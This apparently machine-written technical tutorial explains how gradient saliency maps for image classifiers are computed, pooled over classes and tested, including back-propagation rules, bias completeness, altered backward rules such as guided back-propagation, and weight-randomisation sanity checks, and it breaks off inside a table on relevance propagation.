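# Gradient saliency maps for single images and whole classes: how they are computed, pooled and tested

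## What a saliency map is and what it is asked to show

A gradient saliency map shows how strongly a small change in each pixel of an image would change an image classifier's output. Researchers use these maps to find which parts of a photograph, medical scan or spectrogram a trained neural network responds to. They also average the maps of many images, usually from one class, to describe how the classifier treats the class as a whole. Both uses depend on the derivative of the classifier's output with respect to its input, and most disputes about them concern what that derivative means.

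### From class scores to gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes an image as numbers and returns one number per class. A grey image has one number per pixel and a colour image has three (red, green and blue), so a colour image 224 pixels on each side is 150,528 numbers. The number returned for each class is called the class score or logit, and a high score for "dog" means that the classifier favours that label. Scores can be any real number, and a final step called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For a class c with score S_c, the probability is P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k). With two classes, scores of 2 and 0 become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

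Saliency maps usually start from the class score before the softmax, because a probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. If the second score above drops from 0 to −2, the probability of the first class rises from 0.88 to 0.98 even though its own score has not changed.

The gradient of a score is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each input number. Each derivative is the rate at which the score changes when that number changes and all the others stay fixed. Estimating these derivatives by changing the inputs one at a time would take 150,528 extra runs of the network for a single image. Back-propagation computes them all in one pass by applying the chain rule from the output back towards the input. Training uses the same procedure to compute derivatives with respect to the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. For a saliency map, the weights stay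 fixed and the calculation continues back to the pixels.

The easiest case is a linear classifier. It multiplies each pixel value in x by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b, giving the score S = w·x + b. The derivative of S with respect to a pixel is that pixel's weight, so the weights are the sensitivities. Because the weights are the same for every image, one map of them serves for any single image and for the whole class.

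Deep networks are not linear, but Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, extended the idea to them by treating the network as linear near one image x₀. The first-order Taylor approximation of the score there is S(x) ≈ S(x₀) + w·(x − x₀), where w is now the gradient of S at x₀. To get one value per pixel, they took the magnitude of each derivative and, for colour images, kept the largest value across the three channels. Because w is computed at x₀, another image can have a different gradient.

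Simonyan and colleagues read the map as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the score most, and they expected those pixels to lie on the object. They turned their maps into bounding boxes, using colour segmentation because a map may mark only the most discriminative part of an object. They then entered the 2013 localisation contest of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network had been trained only on image labels, without bounding boxes. The result is decent evidence that the gradient carries information about where the object is, but weaker evidence about what the classifier uses, since a classifier can rely on the background.

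Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) used gradients as explanations before this work. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* defined the "explanation vector" of a data point as the gradient of the predicted class probability at that point. In their largest experiment, they trained a Gaussian process classifier (a probabilistic model that yields smooth class probabilities) to predict whether a chemical compound causes mutations, describing each compound by counts of 142 molecular substructures. They computed the gradient at each of 4,512 test compounds and averaged the results, pooling gradients some years before the practice reached deep image networks. When they ranked the substructures by mean gradient, nine of ten already known to cause mutations were near the top, with a mean rank of 19, and five known to counteract them were near the bottom, with a mean rank of 138.

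### Sensitivity and contribution

A gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the score would change if a feature changed slightly. People who look at a heat map often want to know how much each feature contributed to the score the classifier gave. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses a linear model of an investor's capital after ten years to show that these two measures can rank features in opposite orders and both be correct. The model is C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the contributions are 105,000 and 10,000 dollars, so the first investment accounts for most of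 the capital.

The contributions in this example are gradient times input, which is each input value multiplied by its derivative. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that a sensitivity has units of output per unit of input, while a contribution has units of output. It also uses the function Y = sin(X₁) + cos(X₂). At the origin, the derivative is 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, but the output comes entirely from the cosine term. For this reason, *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) judges plain gradients unsuitable for measuring a feature's effect on one prediction. In its regression test, features with a linear effect always received a relevance of almost exactly one, regardless of how much they contributed to the particular output.

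In images, the distinction is visible at blank pixels. Baehrens and colleagues computed gradients for a classifier of handwritten twos and eights, using a smooth model that approximated the classifier's decisions. For some twos, the gradient was strong on blank pixels where an eight would have strokes. This makes sense because ink there would change the label, but it means the map should not be read as a picture of the ink that made the digit a two.

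The field uses its terms inconsistently. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial, notes that the literature treats attribution, relevance, importance, contribution, sensitivity and saliency as synonyms. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivities "local" and contributions "global", while most other authors use "local" for explanations of one prediction and "global" for explanations of the whole model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, also observe that "importance" has no rigorous mathematical definition. A method must divide one prediction among thousands of features, and infinitely many divisions add up to the right total. Sensitivity, by contrast, has an exact definition, which is a reason to reserve the word for what the gradient measures.

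### One image, a class, and an image that nobody took

Three different objects have similar names. The first is the saliency map of one image, which describes how the classifier behaves near that image. Simonyan and colleagues called theirs an "image-specific class saliency map", where "class" refers only to which class score they differentiated. They averaged ten maps for each picture, but all ten came from cropped and mirrored versions of the same photograph, so the result still described one image.

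A pooled map combines the maps of many images of a class. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Interpretable Analysis of EEG Sleep Stage Scoring* (Vilamala, Madsen and Hansen, 2017) presented an early example from a deep network. They converted recordings of brain activity into colour images, with time along one axis and frequency along the other, and trained a network to assign each image one of five sleep stages. For each stage, they averaged the absolute gradient of the training loss (the error measure that training minimises), rather than of the class score, over all its images. The average is easy to interpret because a given pixel stands for the same frequency and the same moment in the window in every image. This would not be true of photographs of dogs, where the dog's position varies. The published maps come from the nights of a single sleeper, the one on whom the network performed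 best, so they may not represent other sleepers.

The third object, class-score maximisation, uses no real image. Simonyan and colleagues adapted it from 2009 work by Erhan and others. It searches for the input that the network scores highest for a class, starting from an all-zero image. With the weights fixed, each step computes the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels and moves the pixels a little in that direction. The goal is to find the image I that maximises S_c(I) − λ‖I‖², where the second term penalises extreme pixel values. Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximising the probability, but the pictures were less distinct. They attributed this to the effect described above, in which the search can succeed by lowering the scores of other classes.

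Only the pooled map and the synthetic image describe a class. The pooled map summarises what the classifier does on images that exist, while the synthetic image shows an extreme of the scoring function, which may be far from any input the classifier receives in use. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, repeat an example from Ferenc Huszár in which a neuron responds to random noise, but its computed "optimal" input may be a flat grey square that looks nothing like the noise that activates it in practice.

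### Auditing a model and learning from data

People use these maps to learn about the model or, through it, about the world. An auditor, for instance, wants to know whether a classifier relies on something it should not, while a scientist may have no interest in the model itself. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) named these two aims in the title of their paper, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, and *ExplainerPFN* (2026) still describes the choice between them as a well-known tension.

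*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) describes a toy audit. Birchfield says an AI model drafted these lecture notes, so the numbers are only illustrative. A small network learned to tell cats from automobiles on a training set in which every automobile picture had a white square, five pixels on each side, stamped in the top-left corner. It reached 98.0% accuracy on test images with the stamp and 63.0% on clean ones. On stamped images, the saliency map peaked inside that corner 96% of the time, while the map for a network trained without stamps never did. An auditor would call this a success, but someone hoping to learn what automobiles look like would get nothing from the same maps, even though they are accurate. On clean images, the peak still fell in the empty corner 56% of the time. This is expected because the map measures sensitivity, and a white patch there would have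 changed the score.

The chemistry experiment contains the same conflict in a less artificial form. The tenth mutation-causing substructure, aromatic nitrosamine, ranked only 81st. Baehrens and colleagues attributed this to how few compounds contained it, which left too few examples in the training set for the model to learn its effect. The low rank correctly describes the model, which hardly responded to the feature, but it is false as a statement about chemistry. A chemist without prior knowledge would have had no warning of this.

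An attribution method can also credit a feature the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues studied Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among players, here the input features. One version breaks the statistical dependence between features and credits only those the model uses. For a linear model with weights β, it reduces to βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the gradient times the feature's distance from its mean. The other version keeps the dependence and spreads credit over correlated features. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict mortality from four measurements, leaving out body mass index, and the second version still credited body mass index. In an audit that is a mistake, though it reflects a real association in the data.

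Two further experiments compared the two versions. One used loan applications, where resetting the features that the first version ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than resetting those the second ranked highest. The other used real gene-expression data with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the second version recovered more of the 40. The regression model tended to keep one gene from each correlated group and drop the others, so an attribution faithful to the model missed genes that affected the response. A different regression penalty, which lets the model share weight among correlated genes, also helped.

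These experiments concern Shapley values, but a gradient clearly describes the model rather than the data. If a model ignores a feature, the derivative with respect to that feature is exactly zero, however informative the feature is. A gradient is therefore primarily a tool for auditing the model. Using it to learn about the data requires the further assumption that the model has learned the real regularity and not a convenient substitute.

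### Why researchers pool maps

The practical reason for pooling saliency maps is that a test set can hold tens of thousands of images, too many for anyone to study a map for each. Leavitt and Morcos warn that visual inspection invites cherry-picking, deliberate or not, and can work like a Rorschach test, reinforcing what the researcher already believed. Ancona and colleagues note that people judging the methods themselves favour explanations that match their own expectations, and may mark down one that follows the network more closely. Averaging over a whole class at least partly removes the researcher's choice of examples.

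Leavitt and Morcos argue that interpretability research too often assumes, without checking, that the method reflects the model and that the examples shown are representative. Pooling helps with the second assumption but doesn't directly address the first, because an average of maps that misrepresent the model in the same way will misrepresent it too.

How much averaging improves representativeness depends on which images are included. *Anticipation Before Action* (2026), a study of brain signals in mixed reality, averages its maps over participants and correctly classified samples to obtain "a stable picture" of what each of five networks relies on. Its maps come from LIME, which fits a simple model around each input instead of taking a gradient. Leaving out misclassified samples is reasonable if the aim is to learn about the brain, but an auditor would want them included or pooled in a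 separate map.

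## Computing the map with one backward pass

Every pooled map is built from single-image maps, and computing each of those takes two passes through the network. The forward pass calculates the class scores and stores the intermediate values. The backward pass uses back-propagation to calculate how strongly one class score depends on the values at each layer. These derivatives form the backward signal, and the derivatives at the pixels are the input gradient.

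### The rule for each kind of layer

The signal starts as 1 at the chosen class score and 0 at all the others. Each layer then needs a rule that turns the signal at its outputs into a signal at its inputs.

A fully connected layer computes z = Wa + b, where a holds the inputs, W the weights and b the biases. If the signal at the outputs is g, the signal at the inputs is Wᵀg. Each input's signal is the sum of the signals at the outputs it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight. The biases do not appear in Wᵀg because they are constants, and the derivative of a constant is zero.

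A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) gives the backward step for a 3×3 input y and a 2×2 kernel f, which produce a 2×2 output with a backward signal g. The corner input y₁₁ enters only the first output, with weight f₁₁, so it receives g₁₁f₁₁. The central input y₂₂ enters all four outputs, so it receives g₁₁f₂₂ + g₁₂f₂₁ + g₂₁f₁₂ + g₂₂f₁₁. The kernel's entries appear in reverse order, so the whole step is equivalent to padding the signal with zeros and sliding the kernel, rotated by 180 degrees, over it. If the signal is 1 at every output, the corner receives only f₁₁, while the centre receives the sum of all four weights. A pixel's position can therefore affect its gradient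 regardless of what the image shows.

A ReLU, the most common nonlinear step, replaces negative values with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Its slope is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z, so the signal passes unchanged where the forward input was positive and stops everywhere else. At exactly zero there is no derivative, and the rule that Simonyan and colleagues give stops the signal there too. Only the forward value matters, so a negative signal passes through an open ReLU as easily as a positive one. (Guided back-propagation, a later method, changes this rule.)

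Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each small window. A slight change to any other value doesn't affect the output, so the backward pass sends the whole gradient to the position of the largest value and zero to the others.

The weights are the same for every image, but the image determines which ReLUs are active and which positions max pooling selects. As long as these stay the same, the network is exactly linear and its gradient is constant. A network of such layers is therefore piecewise linear, and a saliency map gives the weights of the linear piece that contains the image.

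*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) requires the network to be in evaluation mode because some layers behave differently during training. Dropout, for example, switches off units at random, so each pass in training mode would compute the gradient of a slightly different network.

### A network worked by hand

The following network has two inputs, three hidden units and one class score:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

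h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4)

h₃ = ReLU(x₂)

S = 3h₁ + 2h₂ − h₃

The network's only bias is the −4 in the second unit. At the input (2, 1), the values entering the three ReLUs are 1, −1 and 1, so the second unit is off and S = 3 − 1 = 2. In the backward pass, the hidden units receive gradients of 3, 2 and −1, and the second ReLU changes the 2 to 0. The first unit passes 3 to x₁ and −3 to x₂, and the third passes −1 to x₂. Summing these for each input gives the gradient (3, −4).

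| Step | Input (2, 1) | Input (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Values entering the ReLUs | 1, −1, 1 | 3, 1, 1 |
| Hidden units h₁, h₂, h₃ | 1, 0, 1 | 3, 1, 1 |
| Score S | 2 | 10 |
| Signal after the ReLUs | 3, 0, −1 | 3, 2, −1 |
| Gradient | (3, −4) | (5, −2) |
| Gradient times input | 6 and −4, total 2 | 20 and −2, total 18 |

At (4, 1), the second unit is on and adds 2 to both derivatives. If x₁ rises from 2 to 4 while x₂ stays at 1, the score climbs by 3 per unit until x₁ reaches 3 and by 5 per unit after that, going from 2 to 10. By the absolute value of the derivative, x₂ is the more salient input at (2, 1) and x₁ at (4, 1), even though the network's weights are the same.

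### Gradient times input and the missing bias

Gradient times input adds up to the score at (2, 1), but at (4, 1) it adds up to 18, while the score is 10. On the linear piece that contains (4, 1), the network computes S = 5x₁ − 2x₂ − 8, and gradient times input leaves out the −8. This term is h₂'s bias of −4 multiplied by the weight of 2 between h₂ and the score. At (2, 1), h₂'s ReLU outputs zero, so the bias has no effect.

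Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove the general result. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number k multiplies the score by k, so f(kx) = k·f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to k and setting k to 1 gives ∇f(x)·x = f(x), which means that gradient times input has the completeness property. With biases b, the identity becomes

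f(x) = ∇ₓf · x + ∇_b f · b

In the example at (4, 1), the second term is 2 × (−4) = −8. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* tested this identity numerically, and the two sides agreed to within about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error.

Biases can be a large part of a real network's score. Srinivas and Fleuret also count implicit biases, such as the running averages stored by batch normalisation (a layer that rescales intermediate values), and observed that these are often much larger than the explicit ones. Wang and colleagues report that a model using only its bias terms correctly classified more than 30% of the test images in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. This is possible because the image still determines which ReLUs are open, and therefore which biases contribute to the score.

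The gradient gives no rule for dividing the −8 between the two inputs. An equal split makes the contributions 16 and −6, while assigning all of it to x₁ makes them 12 and −2, and both pairs add up to 10. More generally, Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no map with one number per input can always stay the same throughout a linear piece and also account for the full score. This is because a linear function of D inputs has D weights and a bias, or D + 1 numbers in total, while the map has only D.

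Another option is to stop the backward pass before the pixels. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) points out that a score can be split at any layer, with the biases of later layers making up the remainder. In the example at (4, 1), the hidden units contribute 9, 2 and −1, which add up to the full score of 10. But these contributions still have to be related to the image. Srinivas and Fleuret attempt this with FullGrad, which turns the bias contributions of convolutional layers into image-shaped maps and adds them to gradient times input. It takes magnitudes and rescales each map before adding them, so the final map no longer sums to the score. Wang and colleagues note that the practical version also leaves out the biases of fully connected layers.

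### Score or probability

The backward pass can also start from the softmax probability P_c. The derivative of P_c with respect to its own score is P_c(1 − P_c), and with respect to another class's score S_k it is −P_c·P_k. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the chain rule gives

∇P_c = P_c · Σ_{k≠c} P_k (∇S_c − ∇S_k)

When the classifier is confident, P_c is close to 1 and every other P_k is close to 0, so every term in the sum is small. With two classes, the difference between the two score gradients is multiplied by P_c(1 − P_c). This factor is 0.105 when the winning score leads by 2, but only 0.000045 when it leads by 10. The probability then barely changes with the pixels, even if the score responds to them as strongly as before. In a two-class problem, this shrinks the whole map without changing its pattern, so a single image's map looks the same after rescaling, but the shrinkage matters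 when someone combines maps from several images.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, acknowledge the problem but generally prefer probabilities. Their best argument is that adding the same quantity to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even if that quantity depends on the image. Suppose the worked network has a second class whose score is always 0. Adding 4x₂ to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the gradient of the first score at (2, 1) goes from (3, −4) to (3, 0), and x₂ disappears from the map. Two networks that give identical probabilities can therefore have very different score maps, even though the gradient of the probability is the same for both.

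They also consider the logarithm of the probability, whose negative is the usual training loss when the labelled class is c. Its gradient is the sum above without the leading factor P_c, so it also vanishes for confident predictions. In their preliminary tests, maps from log-probabilities mostly looked the same as maps from probabilities. They say class scores may work better for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM (which uses gradients at a late convolutional layer). The same reasoning applies to plain saliency maps, which also rely on the gradient at a single point.

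Papers disagree on whether to differentiate the class score or the probability. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) says that score-based maps can highlight regions belonging to other classes, and that these regions may lower the target's probability. It also proves that a Grad-CAM map made from a probability is a combination of the score-based maps of all the classes. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that explaining scores gave better localisation, and notes that it is often unclear which of the two an attribution method uses. Differentiating the difference between two scores, S_c − S_k, can avoid the problems of both options, because a quantity added to both scores cancels out and the gradient doesn't shrink as confidence grows. However, the map then concerns only those two classes.

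### Turning the gradient into a picture

The gradient of a colour image has three signed numbers per pixel, and a heat map usually shows one. A positive derivative means that raising the pixel's value raises the score, but a pixel can be evidence for the class whether its derivative is positive or negative. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give the example of a ball, whose pixels have positive gradients when it is white on a dark background and negative ones when it is dark on a bright background, although it is equally good evidence in both pictures. They found that magnitudes gave clearer maps for ImageNet photographs. Signs are more useful for handwritten digits that are always white on black, because a positive gradient then consistently means that making the pixel whiter would raise the score.

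Combining the colour channels loses further information. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest magnitude across the channels, so a pixel with derivatives (5, 0, 0) appears brighter than one with (3, 3, 3). Adding the magnitudes would reverse that order, since the totals are 5 and 9. Adding the signed values gives the effect of changing all three channels by the same amount. For derivatives of (4, −4, 0) that effect is zero, although a shift from green to red would change the score considerably. The maximum would show this pixel but not which colour mattered.

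A few pixels usually have much larger gradients than the rest. If one pixel has a value of 100 and all the others are below 1, a linear brightness scale makes the picture almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues cap values at the 99th percentile, which affects about 500 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. The usual next step is to rescale the map to run from 0 to 1, often with a colour scale from blue to red. This makes the pattern visible but removes the overall size of the gradients, so a map can look as vivid when the score barely responds to the image as when it responds strongly. Colours can therefore be compared within a map but not between maps.

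Some methods multiply the gradient by the input before any of these steps. The resulting maps are usually sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues caution that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph, since an edge in the image produces an edge in the product even if the gradient has none. Pixels with a value of 0 can never appear on the map, and preprocessing determines which pixels those are. If black is coded as 0, a black ball on a white background stays dark on the map however much the classifier depends on it. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on images with the average subtracted, so the missing pixels would be those that match the average.

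### The 2013 localisation result

Simonyan and colleagues drew a box around the object using the saliency map averaged over a photograph's ten crops. They modelled the object's colours from the most salient 5% of pixels and the background's from the least salient 30%. The GraphCut segmentation algorithm then divided the whole image into foreground and background by colour, and the box enclosed the largest connected piece of foreground. They repeated this for each of the network's five highest-ranked classes.

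The ImageNet contest counted an image as correct if one of five guesses had both the right label and a box that overlapped the true one by at least 50%, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. On this measure, the saliency method had an error of 46.4% and the winner had 29.9%. The winner, which Sermanet, Eigen and colleagues (2013) describe in *OverFeat*, was trained on labelled boxes. Simonyan and colleagues' entry from the year before was also fully supervised but used older techniques, and it had an error of 50.0% on the same dataset.

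The 46.4% error includes wrong labels as well as bad boxes. The network's five guesses missed the right label on 17.7% of validation images. If the test images were about as hard, roughly 35% of those the network labelled correctly had a poor box. The successes depend on the colour segmentation as well as on the gradient.

Gradient maps locate objects only modestly better than a guess that ignores both the image and the network. Sermanet and colleagues note that ImageNet's classification photographs mostly show a large object near the centre, which favours such a guess. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) compared several methods with a fixed central box covering half the image. The fixed box had an error of 46.3%, and boxes from gradient maps had an error of 41.7%. These figures aren't comparable with the contest's, because this test supplied the correct label. In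 *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) ran a similar comparison on OpenImages, another photograph collection, scoring how well each map separated object pixels from background pixels. A bright spot in the centre scored 46.7 and the input gradient 54.8, where higher is better. Class activation mapping, which reads its map from the last convolutional layer, scored 60.5. Choe and colleagues blurred the gradient maps heavily, with a kernel size of 127, so their score doesn't test the fine detail.

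A localisation score can't prove that a map is faithful or unfaithful to the classifier. The central box scores fairly well although it contains no information about any classifier, and a faithful map can score poorly. Choe and colleagues illustrate the second case with photographs of ducks, where water can be a better sign of the class than the duck's feet. Suppose that water raises the probability of "duck" to 0.7 and feet raise it to 0.5. A map with these values can't separate the duck from its background, because any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. They prove that this happens whenever some background cue predicts the class better than some part of the object does.

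Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, state that such tests assume a well-trained model bases its predictions on the object itself. They add that a good map need not cover the whole object, because the model may rely on only a few parts of it. The pointing game, one of the tests they use, allows for this by checking only whether the brightest pixel lies on the object, but it still assumes that the model relies on the object. In Birchfield's toy audit, a correct map of a stamped automobile would peak on the white square and count as a miss.

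## Altered backward rules and whether their maps depend on the model

Plain gradient maps of photographs usually look grainy. Several researchers have altered the backward pass to get cleaner maps, which often show a crisp outline of the object. But an edge detector can draw a crisp outline without any classifier, so the outline is not evidence that the map is faithful. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore tested saliency methods by replacing the model's weights with random numbers and checking whether the map changed. A map that does not change cannot reflect what the model learned.

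### Three changes to the backward pass

DeconvNet, which *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied to image classifiers, runs a convolutional network in reverse to trace one unit's activity back to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that this is almost the same as back-propagation. Both use the same rules for convolutional and max-pooling layers, though DeconvNet has its own term, "switch", for the recorded position of the largest value in a pooling window. They differ at the ReLU, where back-propagation stops the signal if the forward input was negative, while DeconvNet stops it if the signal itself is negative, regardless of the forward input.

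Guided back-propagation, introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), passes a signal backward only if both the signal and the forward input are positive. The method was meant for networks without max-pooling, where DeconvNet has no switches and often works poorly.

In the example network from the previous section, the three hidden units receive backward signals of 3, 2 and −1. The second unit is off at the input (2, 1), and all three are on at (4, 1).

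| Rule | Signal after the ReLUs at (2, 1) | Map at (2, 1) | Map at (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3, 0, −1 | (3, −4) | (5, −2) |
| DeconvNet | 3, 2, 0 | (5, −1) | (5, −1) |
| Guided back-propagation | 3, 0, 0 | (3, −3) | (5, −1) |

DeconvNet gives the same map for both inputs. Because the network has no max-pooling, DeconvNet uses nothing from the forward pass, so its map cannot depend on the image. Guided back-propagation does respond to the image, but it leaves out the third hidden unit, which lowers the score. If that unit's weight went from −1 to −5, the score at (2, 1) would fall from 2 to −2 and the plain gradient would become (3, −8), but the guided map would stay at (3, −3). The altered maps also no longer give the score's exact rate of change. A small increase in x₂ at (2, 1) lowers the score at a rate of 4, not 3 or 1.

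Grad-CAM, from *Grad-CAM* (2016), keeps the ordinary ReLU rule but stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. This layer outputs a stack of small grids, or channels, each showing where in the image one learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM gives each channel k a weight, which is the average derivative of the class score over the channel's Z positions:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S/∂A^k_ij

Grad-CAM then adds up the channels A^k, each multiplied by its weight α_k, and sets negative totals to zero, so the map is ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k). In VGG-16, a common 16-layer network, the map is a 14 by 14 grid, and each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels when the map is stretched over a 224 by 224 photograph. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this coarse map by the guided back-propagation map to recover fine detail.

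### Randomising weights and labels

Adebayo and colleagues worked mainly with Inception v3, a deep network trained on ImageNet, and with smaller networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). In their cascading test, they randomised the layer that outputs the class scores, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the first layer. This took 17 steps for Inception. After each step, they compared the new map with the original. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest as trained.

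They compared maps in four ways. Two used Spearman rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels, once with signs kept and once on absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and the fourth correlated the directions of edges in the two maps. As a baseline, they compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with white noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero. This is a low baseline, though, because two maps of the same photograph may share some structure even if one comes from a useless model.

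The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially once the weights were random. Guided back-propagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change on any of the networks, however many layers were random. In one example, a network trained to estimate bone age and one with entirely random weights produced guided maps of a child's hand X-ray that looked virtually the same.

Whether Grad-CAM passes the test depends on the measure, because by SSIM its maps for Inception stayed about as close to the originals as the guided maps did. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found in *When Explanations Lie* (2019) that a bug in the code had kept the guided maps identical when the early layers were randomised. Guided maps do depend on those layers, so the claim that they never change is too strong, and the X-ray example may partly reflect the bug. Guided maps still fail the test at later layers, since Sixt and colleagues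 also found that the maps stayed the same when they randomised the last layer.

For the test on labels, which used only the digit and clothing images, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks on them until training accuracy exceeded 95%. The networks could reach this accuracy only by memorising the labels, and they did no better than guessing on new images. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again, and this time the guided back-propagation map visibly changed too. It still gave positive values to most of the digit, though, and a viewer could easily take it for a sensible explanation. The test on weights therefore gives stronger evidence against guided back-propagation than the test on labels does.

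### Maps that keep their look but lose their signs

Gradient times input and integrated gradients both gave mixed results. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path from a baseline to the image, then multiplies the average by the difference between the image and the baseline. After several blocks of Inception were randomized, both kinds of map still showed a bird's outline. The rank correlation stayed high for absolute values but fell to about zero for signed values almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

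Multiplying by the input explains both results. Pixels coded as 0 stay blank in the product, so a digit on a black background keeps its shape whatever the gradient is. Inside the digit, a random gradient is as likely to be positive as negative, so the signs are scrambled. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying images by random vectors, without using a network, and found that the image's structure dominated the product. Displaying or averaging only magnitudes therefore discards the signs, the part of the map that changed with the model.

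Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect by computing integrated gradients with and without multiplying by the input. Without the multiplication, the maps looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original was roughly half as high. They used at most ten images, but the difference is large and has an obvious cause. Their advice to compare the two versions before interpreting a map is easy to follow. For a text classifier, both versions changed as soon as randomisation began, partly because summing over the many numbers that represent each word cancels most of the input's pattern.

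Plain gradients can also show edges in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues considered a network with a single random 3×3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are on. In an even patch of sky they are all on or all off, so every pixel there has the same gradient. At the edge of a roof the pattern of active ReLUs changes, so the gradient does too. A recognisable outline in a gradient map may therefore come from the convolutional structure alone.

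### Guided back-propagation as image recovery

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed why guided maps look clean. They analysed a network with one convolutional layer of many random filters, a ReLU and a final layer of random weights. They proved that guided back-propagation through this network approximately returns the input image, whichever class score it starts from. In the same network, the plain gradient and DeconvNet return random noise.

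With random filters, guided back-propagation reproduces the image patch by patch. For each small patch y, it adds up the filters w that respond positively to the patch (w·y > 0) and have a positive weight to the class score. Random filters point in all directions, but those with w·y > 0 all have a positive component along y. When many of them are added, their components in other directions cancel, which leaves a scaled copy of the patch.

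The plain gradient also uses only the filters that respond positively to the patch, but it multiplies them by weights that are negative as often as positive, so their contributions cancel. DeconvNet keeps only the positive weights but includes filters that respond negatively to the patch, and these cancel the others. With max-pooling, the largest response in a window is usually positive, so the switches select mostly filters that respond positively to the patch, and DeconvNet recovers the image too, though imperfectly.

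Recovery is easier when the filters are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that it takes at most about 1,000 filters covering 3×3 colour pixels to bring the error below 0.1. A fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse guided picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

The proof does not apply directly to trained networks, because their filters are not random. Their first-layer filters respond mostly to edges, so that layer removes patches without edges, and later layers remove more. The guided map shows a filtered copy of the image, which Nie and colleagues call partial recovery. They also argue that the choice of class hardly changes the map, because the weights leading into different units of VGG-16's first fully connected layer have almost the same distribution. This part of the argument is less secure, since they compared the weights of only two units.

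Their experiments support the conclusion, however. For 10,000 ImageNet images, they computed maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between the two maps. The distance was much smaller for guided back-propagation and DeconvNet than for plain gradients. They also made a barely noticeable change to a photograph of a panda that caused the network to label it a busby, a tall fur hat. This changed the gradient map drastically but hardly affected the guided and DeconvNet maps.

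Pooling the maps does not correct this. If each map is roughly a filtered copy of its image, the average over a class is roughly a filtered copy of the average image. For aligned images, such as centred digits or chest X-rays, this average could look like a convincing summary of what the classifier relies on while mostly showing what the images have in common.

### Convergence of the backward signal

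Sixt and colleagues found a related problem in methods that send back a relevance score instead of a derivative. Several of these, including a common version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), divide each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting signal into a multiple of the same vector. The class score determines the starting signal, so it ends up affecting only the map's overall scale, which is lost when the map is rescaled for display.

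The table shows how quickly this can happen in a small example, where two opposite starting signals pass back through identical layers of two units each. In every layer, the first unit passes 60% of its relevance to the first unit below and 40% to the second, while the second unit passes 30% to the first and 70% to the second.

| Layers passed | All relevance starts in the first unit | All relevance starts in the second unit |
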